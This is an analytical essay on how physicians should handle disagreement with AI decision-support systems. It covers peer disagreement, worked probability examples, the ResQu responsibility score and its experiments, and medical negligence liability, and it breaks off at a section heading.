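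Their assumption that the system is better informed is harder to satisfy than the one about accuracy. They cite a system for retinal scans with an error rate of 5.5% in recommending referrals, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. The gap narrowed considerably when specialists also had the patient histories and clinical notes they normally use. A physician who has examined the patient often has information that the software lacks. In those cases, a system with a better record on images alone isn't the better-informed source that the argument requires.

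Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, consider a more even disagreement, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently and with similar confidence. They think it would seem reasonable for the dermatologist to yield, since the developers probably trained and tested the algorithm on the opinions of several experts. On this view, other dermatologists have in effect outvoted her. But Grote and Berens don't recommend yielding as a general policy. They mainly argue that such algorithms bring trade-offs, both in what clinicians can know and in what they ought to do. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, cite one such drawback from Grote and Berens, that physicians may stop proposing rare diagnoses if every conflict with the software puts their competence in doubt.

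Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, object to both versions. They say that researchers often exaggerate how well these systems perform in practice, and that accuracy is only one of the things that matter when choosing a treatment. They also point out that even when Bjerring and Busch allow for a physician's know-how, they treat it as something that might excuse her for not following the system. This puts the burden of proof on the physician to defend her judgement, without requiring anyone to defend the system's output.

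### Keeping the final word

Hardly anyone argues that an expert should override a system every time the two differ. Pozzi and colleagues use the term "overruling approach" mostly for laws and guidelines that require a human to be able to override the system. They object that such rules don't say when overriding is appropriate. A physician who simply dislikes software can dismiss a reliable system and still comply with the rules.

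The best argument for giving the physician the final word is that software can't bear responsibility. Kempt and colleagues make this argument, which gives her what they call a "prerogative to be wrong". But having the right to decide doesn't make her answer any more likely to be correct.

Overriding a machine can also injure people. Pozzi and colleagues cite the Smiler, a roller coaster at the Alton Towers theme park, where five people suffered serious injuries in 2015 after someone overrode a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that the accident had nothing to do with medical AI, and that researchers have largely neglected cases in which a clinician harms a patient by rejecting a correct output. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because a wrong override looks like any other missed diagnosis in the file unless the hospital keeps the software's output.

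### Asking another physician

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, begin with how medicine already uses second opinions. A patient may ask for one, a physician may consult a colleague, or the rules may require one, as they do in breast cancer screening in Germany. Whoever gives a second opinion should take as much care as if it were the first. The two physicians are then equals who have judged the same evidence, and philosophers call a conflict between them a *peer disagreement*. Kempt and Nagel adopt the view that each physician should give the other's opinion the same weight as her own, and so become less confident when they differ.

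Kempt and Nagel then ask whether software could take the colleague's place. They conclude that it can do so only in part. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reconstruct their argument as three premises:

1. When a second opinion conflicts with hers, the physician in charge has to justify her final diagnosis in a way that she doesn't when the two agree.
2. If the second opinion comes from a human, they can exchange reasons, which allows her to reach a justified decision.
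3. She can't exchange reasons with an opaque system.

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a physician must get a second opinion from another physician if the system's diagnosis contradicts hers. If the two diagnoses match, she may go ahead.

One might reply, as to Baum and colleagues, that a system's track record could take the place of reasons. Kempt and Nagel answer with a story about a physician who consults a colleague because of his excellent record. The colleague disagrees with her diagnosis and dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They say that she may not simply adopt his diagnosis, since he can no longer bear responsibility for it. That seems right, but she would be foolish to ignore his diagnosis. A reliable colleague's last note diagnosing a bleed would give her a good reason to look again, and so would a flag from a reliable system. So the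 story supports the demand that she do something further, but not their claim that a track record is too general to bear on a particular disagreement.

The rule works only if the physician forms her own diagnosis first. In a shorter piece, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel warn that she might consult the system first and then construct a diagnosis to fit its output. No disagreement would then arise, and she would never have to call a colleague. They suggest software that only reacts to a physician's diagnosis, and an appeal to professional ethics. In the longer paper, they concede that the rule sacrifices some of the software's speed. They don't apply it where no doctors are available, since a patient there needs some diagnosis more than a careful allocation of responsibility.

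Another doubt is whether physicians exchange reasons when they ask for second opinions. A patient who visits another physician may bring back only the conclusion, and colleagues in the same department often consult each other informally. If a colleague glances at the scan and says it looks fine, the radiologist gains no new reasons. In practice, the human colleague may differ less from the software than the argument requires. He could still give his reasons if asked later, which may be enough for accountability.

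Kempt and Nagel also describe the colleague's job in two ways. In the longer paper, the colleague and the physician in charge resolve the conflict by discussing their reasons. In the shorter piece, the colleague may "break the tie", which requires only a vote. A physician who changes her report because she was outvoted can tell the patient little about his scan.

### Whether agreement needs a justification too

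Jongsma and Sand argue that agreement can create a special need for justification, just as disagreement can. A physician who asks for a second opinion already has doubts. She should be able to say why she asked, why she chose that colleague and what she learned, even if he agrees with her. Two physicians may also reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find out only by comparing their reasons. With an opaque system, the physician can't make this comparison. If she takes its output as confirmation, she has to explain why.

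Jongsma and Sand conclude that Kempt and Nagel's reasoning for consulting a second physician when the system and the first physician disagree also requires one when they agree. The hospital would then need a second physician for every patient in addition to the software, which would make diagnosis slower than before. Jongsma and Sand consider this a substantial reason to reject the rule. The alternatives they mention include making systems easier to understand and training physicians to notice when a system's accuracy declines.

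Pozzi and colleagues also warn of what other researchers have called "false confirmation", in which a clinician and a system agree on a wrong answer and the agreement makes the clinician more certain of it.

Jongsma and Sand are right that relying on agreement needs a justification, but that doesn't mean it needs the same justification as overriding the system. The physician might defend her reliance on the grounds that she and the software are rarely wrong together, but she would need figures on how often that happens.

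### A worked example

The figures in this illustration are invented. A disease affects 10% of patients. The expert detects 90% of the patients who have it (a sensitivity of 0.90) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (a specificity of 0.95). The system has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.90. Their errors are independent given the truth, so the system is no more likely to miss a sick patient because the expert missed that patient too, and the same goes for false alarms. Among 10,000 patients, the results would on average be:

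| Expert | System | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | Chance of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 810 | 45 | 94.7% |
| Yes | No | 90 | 405 | 18.2% |
| No | Yes | 90 | 855 | 9.5% |
| No | No | 10 | 7,695 | 0.13% |

Among 1,000 sick patients, the expert misses 100, and the system flags 90 of those. Among 9,000 healthy patients, the expert clears 8,550, and the system wrongly flags 855 of those. If the expert clears a patient and the system flags the same patient, the chance that the patient is sick is therefore 90 / (90 + 855), or about 9.5%.

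The expert's "no" is still probably right. If she deferred to the system and diagnosed the disease, she would be wrong about nine times in ten. But based on her own reading, the patient had only about a 1.2% chance of having the disease, and the system's flag has made that chance eight times as high.

Whether she should check further depends on how much worse a missed case is than a needless check. Suppose it is 20 times as bad, and a check always reveals the truth. If *p* is the chance of disease, she should check when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/21, about 4.8%. When the system flags disease and she doesn't see it, the chance is 9.5%, so she should check. When she sees disease and the system doesn't flag it, the chance is 18.2%, so she shouldn't drop her finding just because the system disagrees. When both readings are negative, the chance is only 0.13%, and she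 should let the patient go.

On these figures, Kempt and Nagel are right to treat agreement and disagreement differently. Checking everyone whom the expert cleared but the system flagged would find 90 sick patients, which is worth 1,800 needless checks, and would involve only 855. Checking everyone whom both cleared would find 10 sick patients, which is worth only 200 needless checks, but would involve 7,695. As Jongsma and Sand say, agreement still needs a justification, and this calculation provides one.

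The example also shows why we shouldn't always believe the more accurate system. Suppose the system had a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.96, both better than the expert's. If it flagged a patient whom she had cleared, the chance of disease would be about 22%, so the system would still probably be wrong. Her reading is evidence even though the system is more accurate. Bjerring and Busch could reply that their imagined system would already have taken account of everything she noticed, so her "no" would add nothing. But that assumes much more than superior accuracy.

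The rule of disagreement doesn't suit every disease, however. If only 1% of patients had this disease, a patient whom the expert cleared but the system flagged would have less than a 1% chance of having it, and a check wouldn't be worthwhile. Whether the rule saves work also depends on what the hospital does now. In the example, the expert and the system disagree on 1,440 of the 10,000 patients. A screening programme in which two physicians read every scan could use the system to avoid about 86% of its second readings, but a hospital where physicians currently seek second opinions on 5% of patients would need almost three times as many.

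### When both readers make the same errors

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the expert and the system make their errors independently. A thin bleed against the skull is hard for both people and software to detect, and software trained on experts' opinions can learn to miss the same cases they do. Suppose the system misses 50 of the 100 sick patients whom the expert misses, instead of 10, while its overall accuracy stays the same. If false alarms remain independent, the chance of disease after two negative readings rises from 0.13% to about 0.65%, and the chance after a flag on a patient whom she cleared falls from 9.5% to about 5.5%. Shared misses therefore make two negative readings less reassuring and weaken the evidence from a flag. If the system caught fewer than 43 of those 100 patients, checking its flags would no longer be worthwhile.

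Shared false alarms have the opposite effect, making the system's flag on a patient the expert has cleared more likely to be correct. If calcium causes the software and the expert to raise false alarms on the same scans, fewer of these flags will be due to calcium. With 50 shared misses, and with the system sharing half of the expert's false alarms, the chance that such a flag is correct is about 6.9%.

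If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a needless check, checking patients whom both readers cleared is not justified. A miss would have to be about 770 times as bad if the readers' errors are independent, or about 150 times as bad if they share 50 misses. Jongsma and Sand's worry about agreement is therefore strongest for conditions that are deadly if untreated and that people and software tend to miss on the same scans.

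The colleague whom the rule brings in may also make the same errors as the first physician. Under the original figures, if a second physician is as accurate as the first and his errors are independent of both hers and the system's, his "no" on a scan that she cleared and the system flagged lowers the chance of disease to about 1.1%. His "yes" raises it to about 65%, so either answer settles whether to do a further check. But he had similar training and is looking at the same image. If that leads him to miss half of the 90 sick patients in this group, his "no" leaves a chance of about 5.2%, still high enough to justify a check. The two physicians would then have followed the rule in overriding the software, even though the patient still needed another test. In such cases, new evidence such as a later scan is more useful than another opinion on the same scan.

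### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreement

Kempt and colleagues argue that some conflicts between a physician and a system aren't really disagreements. They describe a physician who uses a system to help detect breast cancer and sees three patients. For one patient, she copies down the wrong treatment history and plans a first treatment, while the system correctly refers to earlier treatments. They call this physician's error a *mistake*. For another patient, who has no complaints, the system misreads the images and reports a very late stage of cancer, which is a *malfunction*. For the third patient, the physician finds no cancer and the system finds an early stage, but she can see how it reached that result and isn't certain enough to reject it.

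They call the conflict over this last patient a *meaningful disagreement*. Such a disagreement requires each side to have a reasonable basis for its answer, so the physician has to be able to see how the evidence could support the system's output. Otherwise, they say, she can't disagree with the system any more than she could with a parrot.

Once an output meets this standard, the physician needs reasons for overriding it, even if she is prepared to take full responsibility for being wrong. Kempt and colleagues base this duty on her moral responsibility as a physician, not on any superior knowledge in the system. They also want her to be able to override without fear of blame. This gives a workable standard of accountability, under which a physician who overrides for no reason has failed in her duty even if she turns out to be right.

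The classification is easier to apply afterwards than at the time. The physician who copied down the wrong history didn't know she had, and a radiologist looking at a flag can't yet tell whether it is a malfunction. The radiologist has to investigate first, and by the time she knows which kind of conflict it was, she usually also knows the answer.

The standard may also excuse too much. If the software only marks a strip, the radiologist may be unable to see how the evidence supports the output. On a strict reading, she then isn't in a meaningful disagreement and doesn't have to give reasons for dismissing the flag, yet in the worked example, a bare flag made the disease eight times as likely. Kempt and colleagues relax the standard where a physician deliberately uses a system to extract evidence that she couldn't get from an image herself. Even a surprising result can then count as a meaningful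 disagreement. The same exception should apply to any system whose error rates the hospital knows.

Kempt and colleagues think that a physician who makes a wrong diagnosis after consulting a system deserves less blame than one who makes the same mistake without consulting one, because she took more perspectives into account. This is plausible if the system agreed with her or misled her, but less so if the system was right and she carelessly overrode it, since she had a warning that the other physician never received.

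### The pulmonary embolism case

Most of these arguments concern diagnosis, where one answer is usually correct, but Pozzi and colleagues consider treatment. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with a history of gut bleeding and chronic kidney disease comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung.

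Untreated acute pulmonary embolism can kill up to 30% of patients. The usual treatment is a blood thinner, which can cause serious bleeding. Some studies suggest that clots as small as this one don't always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily, but the evidence is mixed and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

PE-TER, an invented decision support system, recommends a full dose of blood thinner for a patient. The system has been in routine use for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as clinicians'. Dr Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is worried about taking blood thinners again after bad experiences.

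Pozzi and colleagues argue that none of the three policies handles this case well. If Dr Parker defers to the system, she ignores what she learned by talking to the patient. If she overrides it, she may lose something useful in the recommendation. If she calls a colleague, she may delay an urgent treatment, and the colleague may suggest a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots. The objection about delay is weak because the patient is stable and Dr Parker was going to wait and watch anyway. The objection about a third option is stronger. On a yes-or-no question, a second physician has to agree with either the first physician or the system, but when several treatments are available, all three can differ.

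Pozzi and colleagues trace the problem to the idea that one side must have authority over the other. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which someone who accepts an authority's word on a question has a reason to disregard her other evidence about it. Neither PE-TER nor Dr Parker deserves that status, since each has information that the other lacks. Pozzi and colleagues propose that the physician should instead find out what the disagreement is about, and they distinguish three sources of disagreement.

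PE-TER and Dr Parker may disagree because PE-TER relied mainly on the scan, while she has also seen and spoken to the patient. She can then combine its evidence with her own. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might choose a short course of blood thinner, which carries a lower risk of bleeding than the full dose. In their view, this wouldn't count as overriding PE-TER, because without its recommendation she would have given no drug.

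A compromise isn't always an improvement, though. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compared the patient with stable, generally healthy patients who did best on a full dose. Someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding doesn't obviously belong in that group. If Dr Parker knew about the comparison, she would have good reason to give the recommendation little weight, and moving halfway towards it would expose the patient to some risk of bleeding without justification. She should change her plan only as far as the new information warrants, if at all.

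Dr Parker and PE-TER may also disagree because they weigh the same evidence differently. PE-TER may have the patient's full history and still rate the risk of bleeding as acceptable. There may be no objective level at which a risk becomes too high, so neither has necessarily made an error. Another test wouldn't necessarily help, because they already agree about the clot. Pozzi and colleagues say that after overriding PE-TER, Dr Parker has a duty to tell the patient about the embolism and to monitor it, which she might overlook if she considered the matter closed.

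The remaining source of disagreement is values. PE-TER's recommendation and Dr Parker's plan are both cautious, but PE-TER's guards against the clot and hers guards against a bleed. More data about clots can't settle which danger this patient would rather face, so the sensible response is to ask the patient.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that some disagreements don't need to be resolved. A disagreement may reflect real uncertainty, and a physician who recognises this may watch the patient more carefully and keep other options open. But Dr Parker still has to decide tonight whether to prescribe the drug, even if she leaves open whether she or PE-TER was right. A radiologist has even less room to leave a disagreement unresolved, because she must sign a report that says whether there is a bleed.

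They also reject any standard protocol for handling disagreements and leave more explicit criteria to later research. This makes accountability harder to enforce. An investigator can easily check whether a physician followed the rule of disagreement by finding out whether she called a colleague. If her duty was to consider the source of the disagreement and respond sensibly, the investigator needs to know what she was thinking, which the file may not show. A short note of the conflict, its likely source and her reasons would help, and would still leave her free to respond differently in different cases.

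The patient may need to hear about the disagreement too. Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* describes a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The physician suspects the gut and wants to send the patient home with a follow-up appointment, but the system gives a high probability of a cardiac event and recommends immediate admission. Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether the physician should mention this, given that patients tend to trust experts more when the experts agree. The patient can decide whether going home is worth the risk without being able to diagnose the cause, but a physician who keeps quiet about the system's warning takes that choice away.

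## Measuring how much of a decision is the human's own

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a score between 0 and 1 for the human's unique share in determining an outcome, which they treat as the human's causal responsibility. A radiologist who reports a bleed whenever the software flags one, and never otherwise, would score 0 because she adds nothing to the software's decision.

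### Entropy and the score

The score uses *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a result before learning it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a result that anyone could predict with certainty has an entropy of zero. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time comes in between, at about 0.47 bits, because someone who always bets on heads will usually win. The general formula is

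H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible results and p(x) is the probability of each.

Let X be the expert's choice and Y the system's output. H(X) is the uncertainty about her choice for an observer who knows nothing about the case. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer has seen the system's output. Her score is the second divided by the first:

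H(X|Y) / H(X)

The expert scores 0 if the system's output perfectly predicts her choice, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it at all.

Suppose the software flags 500 of 1,000 scans, and the radiologist reports a bleed on 450 of those and on 50 of the others. She reports a bleed on half of all the scans, so her next report has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. An observer who sees the software's output can predict her report 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so her score is about 0.47. If her reports matched the software's output 98% of the time, her score would be about 0.14.

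An expert who disagrees with the system in one case in ten thus scores almost a half rather than a tenth, because someone who had never seen the output would still match it half the time. The score also depends on how often the software flags a scan. Suppose it flags only 50 of the 1,000 scans, and the radiologist dismisses 20 of those flags and never reports a bleed on an unflagged scan. She again matches the software 98% of the time, but she scores about 0.25.

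The score is easier to calculate from records if the numerator is written as H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the output together. The 2018 paper gives this correctly, but the online text of the 2019 paper in which Douer and Meyer report their experiments subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y). The error makes no difference in the first example, where H(X) and H(Y) both equal one bit. But suppose a radiologist ignores the software and reports a bleed on 10% of scans, while the software flags half of them. The misprinted formula would give her a score of about 2.1, although the maximum is 1.

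### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer also use the model to predict what an ideally rational user would score. They need to know how common the condition is, how serious each kind of error is, and how well the human and the system can each tell whether the condition is present. They express this ability as *detection sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average reading when the condition is present and the average reading when it is absent. With a cutoff halfway between the two averages, a detector with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 about 87%.

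Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that picks out possible targets for an operator, who decides whether to fire. They prove that, under their assumptions, the operator's predicted score falls as the machine's sensitivity improves and rises as her own improves. In their numerical example, her score drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero at three times. If the two are equally sensitive, she scores 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine helps even a poor operator very little. A hospital could therefore lower a radiologist's predicted score just by buying better software.

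The score rises again when the human and the machine's designers disagree about how serious different errors are. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, and she scores under 10% if she and the designers share priorities. If their decision thresholds differ more than tenfold, she scores 40–50%. A rational operator relies less on a machine set to someone else's priorities, even if it is more sensitive than she is.

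The model can also give the same score to an operator who must approve each action and to one who can only veto actions. Douer and Meyer infer that the two arrangements sometimes differ less than people think. But this result depends on leaving time out of the model. In an emergency, a physician may have too little time to stop a treatment that has already begun, and then the difference matters a great deal.

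They conclude from these results that simple demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They assume that meaningful human control requires the human to have some causal share in the decision. The tracking and tracing conditions don't require this, so a hospital could meet them even if its radiologists' measured share was close to zero.

### The two laboratory experiments

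To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Douer and Meyer had students at Tel Aviv University play quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared on the screen as a rectangle. Forty per cent of the items were defective. These were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so a participant could not be sure whether an item was defective. A small square next to the rectangle turned red if a classification system judged the item defective and green if it judged the item intact. The participant then accepted or rejected the item and immediately learned whether she was right. She gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

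The first experiment had 60 participants. The lengths overlapped heavily for half of them, which gave them a sensitivity of 1, and less for the other half, which gave them a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone worked with a weak system, which had a sensitivity of 1, and a strong one, which had a sensitivity of 2.3. They did 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were for practice.

The second experiment had 30 participants, all with the heavy overlap, and two strong systems. One used the threshold that suited the participants' payoffs. The other used a threshold set to miss very few defects, so it showed red on about 80% of items, only about half of which were defective. When it showed green, it was right 99% of the time.

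Douer and Meyer compared the predicted score with the one they calculated from participants' choices. They also asked participants how much they felt they had contributed, using three questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Participants | System | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
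| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, same threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, frequent red signals | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation between measured and predicted scores is 0.98 across the six group averages, but a correlation that high does not rule out large errors. When weak participants used a strong system with a matching threshold, their measured scores were nearly four times the predicted scores in both experiments.

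These participants relied too little on the system. In the first experiment, their combined sensitivity with the strong system was 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Douer and Meyer conclude that the participants overestimated their own ability. Inexperience may also have contributed, because nobody told them how accurate each system was and they had to work it out from the feedback.

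Results were more mixed for the system that often showed red. Participants' responses to its red signals nearly matched the model's recommendation, but they trusted its green signals far too little, even though these were almost always right. Green signals were uncommon, so participants' overall score was still fairly close to the prediction.

Participants' sense of how much they had contributed closely followed the measured scores, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six groups. In both experiments, though, their opinion of the system explained more of that sense than their actual share did. They answered questions about the system and their own contribution in the same questionnaire, so it is hard to know whether one answer shaped the other.

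Most participants were engineering undergraduates doing a simple task with instant feedback, which radiologists rarely get. Douer and Meyer say that later work should test the model in real settings. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a demonstration of the model, also presents its analysis as an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real life.

### Coin tosses, contrarians and coincidences

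A radiologist who ignored the software and tossed a coin for every scan would score 1. Her reports would be useless, but the software would have no influence on them, so the score makes some sense as a measure of causal share. However, a high score is not evidence of good judgement. Douer and Meyer don't claim that it is, and they describe the weak participants as taking on more responsibility than was optimal.

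An expert who always did the opposite of what the system recommended would score 0, because the system's output would predict her choice perfectly. Douer and Meyer interpret a score of 0 as meaning that the human contributed nothing unique. Yet if the hospital replaced this expert with the system, every one of the hospital's reports would change.

A more common problem is that the score falls when the expert and the system agree because both are right. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and the expert and the system each diagnose 90% of patients correctly, with independent errors. The expert never sees the system's output. They agree on 82% of patients, and she scores about 0.68. If both improve to 98%, they agree on about 96%, and her score falls to about 0.24, even though she still makes every decision alone.

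Douer and Meyer describe the score as the part of the outcome that "does not result from automation". But the formula uses only the probabilities with which choices and outputs occur together, so it can't distinguish an expert who followed the system from one who reached the same answer by herself. In the simple case of one output and one choice, the score is one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard measure of association between two variables. Douer and Meyer discuss this coefficient and say their model does more because it represents a whole system of connected parts. Representing the whole system helps in choosing which variables to put into the formula, but the score is still a measure of association.

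A low score usually shows that the software alone would have produced nearly the same decisions. This is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists add anything, but less useful to a patient who wants to know why his scan came back as normal.

An older measure by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, gives almost the opposite result. It sets a person's responsibility at 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make her action decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch before one voter could tip the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. A radiologist with the final say is already decisive, so her responsibility is 1, even if she always defers to the system. Douer and Meyer do not use this measure for system design because it applies to a single known event and leaves out probabilities. But unlike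 their score, it accounts for the fact that she could have written a different report.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) uses causal models, which specify how each variable depends on the others. It measures how blameworthy one action is relative to an alternative, with a discounted version that accounts for costs. Such a model has to specify whether the radiologist's report depends on the flag, so it can distinguish a report the flag influenced from one that only happens to agree with it. Finding out which model is correct is difficult, but it is easier if the hospital has stored her first readings.

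### Judging a single decision

The score is an average over many cases, so it doesn't measure who contributed what in any single case. The radiologist who scores 0.14 in the first example still overrides the software on 2% of scans. If one of those overrides injures a patient, it would be odd to say that only 14% of the decision to override was hers.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) accepts that the average is no use for single events and offers two new measures for them. It begins with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its own risk systems, and its chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that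 turns out to be right, given how many warnings are false.

One of the new measures concerns information. It uses three estimates of the probability that something is wrong, one from the system's output alone, one from the human's own observation alone, and one that combines them. The human's share is

D(combined, system) / [D(combined, system) + D(combined, own)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the combined estimate is the same as the system's, her share is 0, and if it is the same as her own, her share is 1.

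The other measure is how reasonable her action was. It compares the expected value of what she did with that of the best available action, given what she knew. The best action scores 1, and worse ones score less.

The worked example is abstract, but it fits the head scan well. Suppose 20% of scans show a bleed, and the software is somewhat more sensitive than the radiologist. A correct report earns 10 points, a false alarm loses 10 and a missed bleed loses 20. The software flags a bleed, but the radiologist sees strong evidence against one. The chance of a bleed is 72% on the software's evidence alone, 1% on hers alone and 8% on both together. Her share of the information is 79%. Reporting the scan as normal has an expected value of 7.6, compared with −8.4 for reporting a bleed, so she overrides the flag. It turns out that there is a bleed, but her decision still scores 1 for reasonableness.

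This is a good reason not to infer fault from a wrong override. However, the score is less objective than it looks, because it depends on the units in which the investigator expresses the payoffs. In the example, reporting a bleed scores almost 0. Dividing every payoff by ten would leave the choice the same in every way that matters, but it would raise that score to about 0.20. Douer and Meyer say nearly all their scores are close to 0 or 1 because of the exponential function in the formula, but the size of the payoffs they chose is also part of the reason.

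The score also depends on whose payoffs the calculation uses. Douer and Meyer use the values the human places on the outcomes, so a radiologist who cared more about finishing her shift than about missing a bleed could score 1 for dismissing a flag unopened. To judge whether she deserves blame, an investigator would have to use payoffs based on the harm to the patient.

The measure also takes the radiologist's information as given, so it would not capture a failure to enlarge the image. Even for a careful radiologist, the calculation requires a figure for how strongly the strip looked like calcium to her. The file is unlikely to contain one, and if she is asked later, she will already know there was a bleed, which could bias her answer.

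### Why a small share does not excuse

Douer and Meyer worry that people will hold users responsible for harms to which they contributed very little. They think their measures could help courts and regulators by exposing such cases, but they do not recommend how much humans should be involved. Their worry is reasonable, but a small share shows only that someone contributed little, which can happen in more than one way.

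Imagine two radiologists whose reports always match the software's output. One studies every scan and finds each time that the software is right, while the other copies the output without looking at the scans. Both score 0. If a low score excused radiologists from blame, the second could avoid blame by neglecting her job.

Beckers's formal definition of moral responsibility, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, includes a causal condition and a knowledge condition. Douer and Meyer's score is relevant at most to the causal condition. The two radiologists may differ in what they know, since one knows she is signing reports on scans she has not read.

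The predicted score can help tell a poor expert from a poor arrangement. If an ideal user with the radiologist's ability would also score close to 0, the hospital has given her a job in which she can add almost nothing. If an ideal user would score 0.5 and she scores 0.05, she is probably failing to use what she could see for herself. Douer and Meyer suggest using the predicted score as a benchmark in roughly this way. However, one assumption behind the score is that the human and the system observe unrelated features of the case, whereas a radiologist and her software look at the same image.

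Douer and Meyer's participants may have distinguished contribution from responsibility. In the first experiment, weak participants who used the strong system rated their contribution at 2.5 out of 7. Their average agreement that a human aided by that system "remains responsible" for the classification was 4.3. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and conclude that people judge themselves and others alike. But the first question was about the participants' own contribution and the second was about another person's responsibility, and someone can think that a worker added little but is still responsible for the result.

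Other studies also suggest that blame doesn't simply follow causal share. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found in three studies with 628 participants that people blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

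## What law and professional rules say about the final decision

A patient who sues a clinician for negligence has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. He doesn't have to show how much of the decision was her own. She breaches the duty if her care falls below the *standard of care*, roughly what a competent practitioner in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. She is therefore not liable just because her answer was wrong or because software gave a different one.

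### Negligence in choosing a treatment

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this standard to a physician whose software recommends treatments. In its example, a woman with ovarian cancer needs chemotherapy. The system may recommend the standard dose or a very different one, its recommendation may be right or wrong for her, and the physician may follow or reject it. This gives eight scenarios. The last column below shows what would probably happen if following the system became accepted practice.

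| System recommends | For this patient, that is | Physician | Injury | Liable under current law? | Liable if following the system were accepted practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Yields | No | No | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Overrides | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Yields | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Overrides | No | No | No |
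| Nonstandard dose | Right | Yields | No | No | No |
| Nonstandard dose | Right | Overrides | Yes | Probably not | Possibly |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Yields | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| Nonstandard dose | Wrong | Overrides | No | No | No |

Without an injury, there is no basis for a lawsuit. In the four scenarios with an injury, liability under current law depends on the dose the patient received, not on whether the physician followed the system's recommendation. A physician who gives the standard dose is probably not liable, even if she rejected a correct recommendation for a different dose. If she gives a nonstandard dose and it harms the patient, she is probably liable, whether or not the system recommended it.

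AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price and colleagues conclude the "safest" way for physicians to use a decision support system is to confirm what they already planned to do. This protects physicians but deprives patients of some of the system's benefit. A system can improve care most when it correctly recommends something physicians would not otherwise have done, and current law gives them a reason to ignore exactly those recommendations.

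If following the system became accepted practice, two of the eight results could change, but probably not at the same time. HealthExec quotes Price and colleagues' prediction that physicians will be able to cite a system's advice to defend nonstandard care well before courts hold anyone liable for rejecting it. One reason is that many US courts protect a physician who follows a practice that a respectable minority of her profession accepts. This rule would first protect physicians who follow the system and later those who still give the old dose, so for some years a physician might be able to defend either choice. Jurors may take a system's advice into account before legal doctrine changes, since Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, found that members of the US public already weigh both standard care and the system's advice.

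Even then, the standard of care would probably not require a physician to accept every recommendation. A competent physician would still reject an obviously dangerous dose. Courts would have to decide what else she should check, such as whether anyone had tested the system on patients like hers.

### Negligence in making a diagnosis

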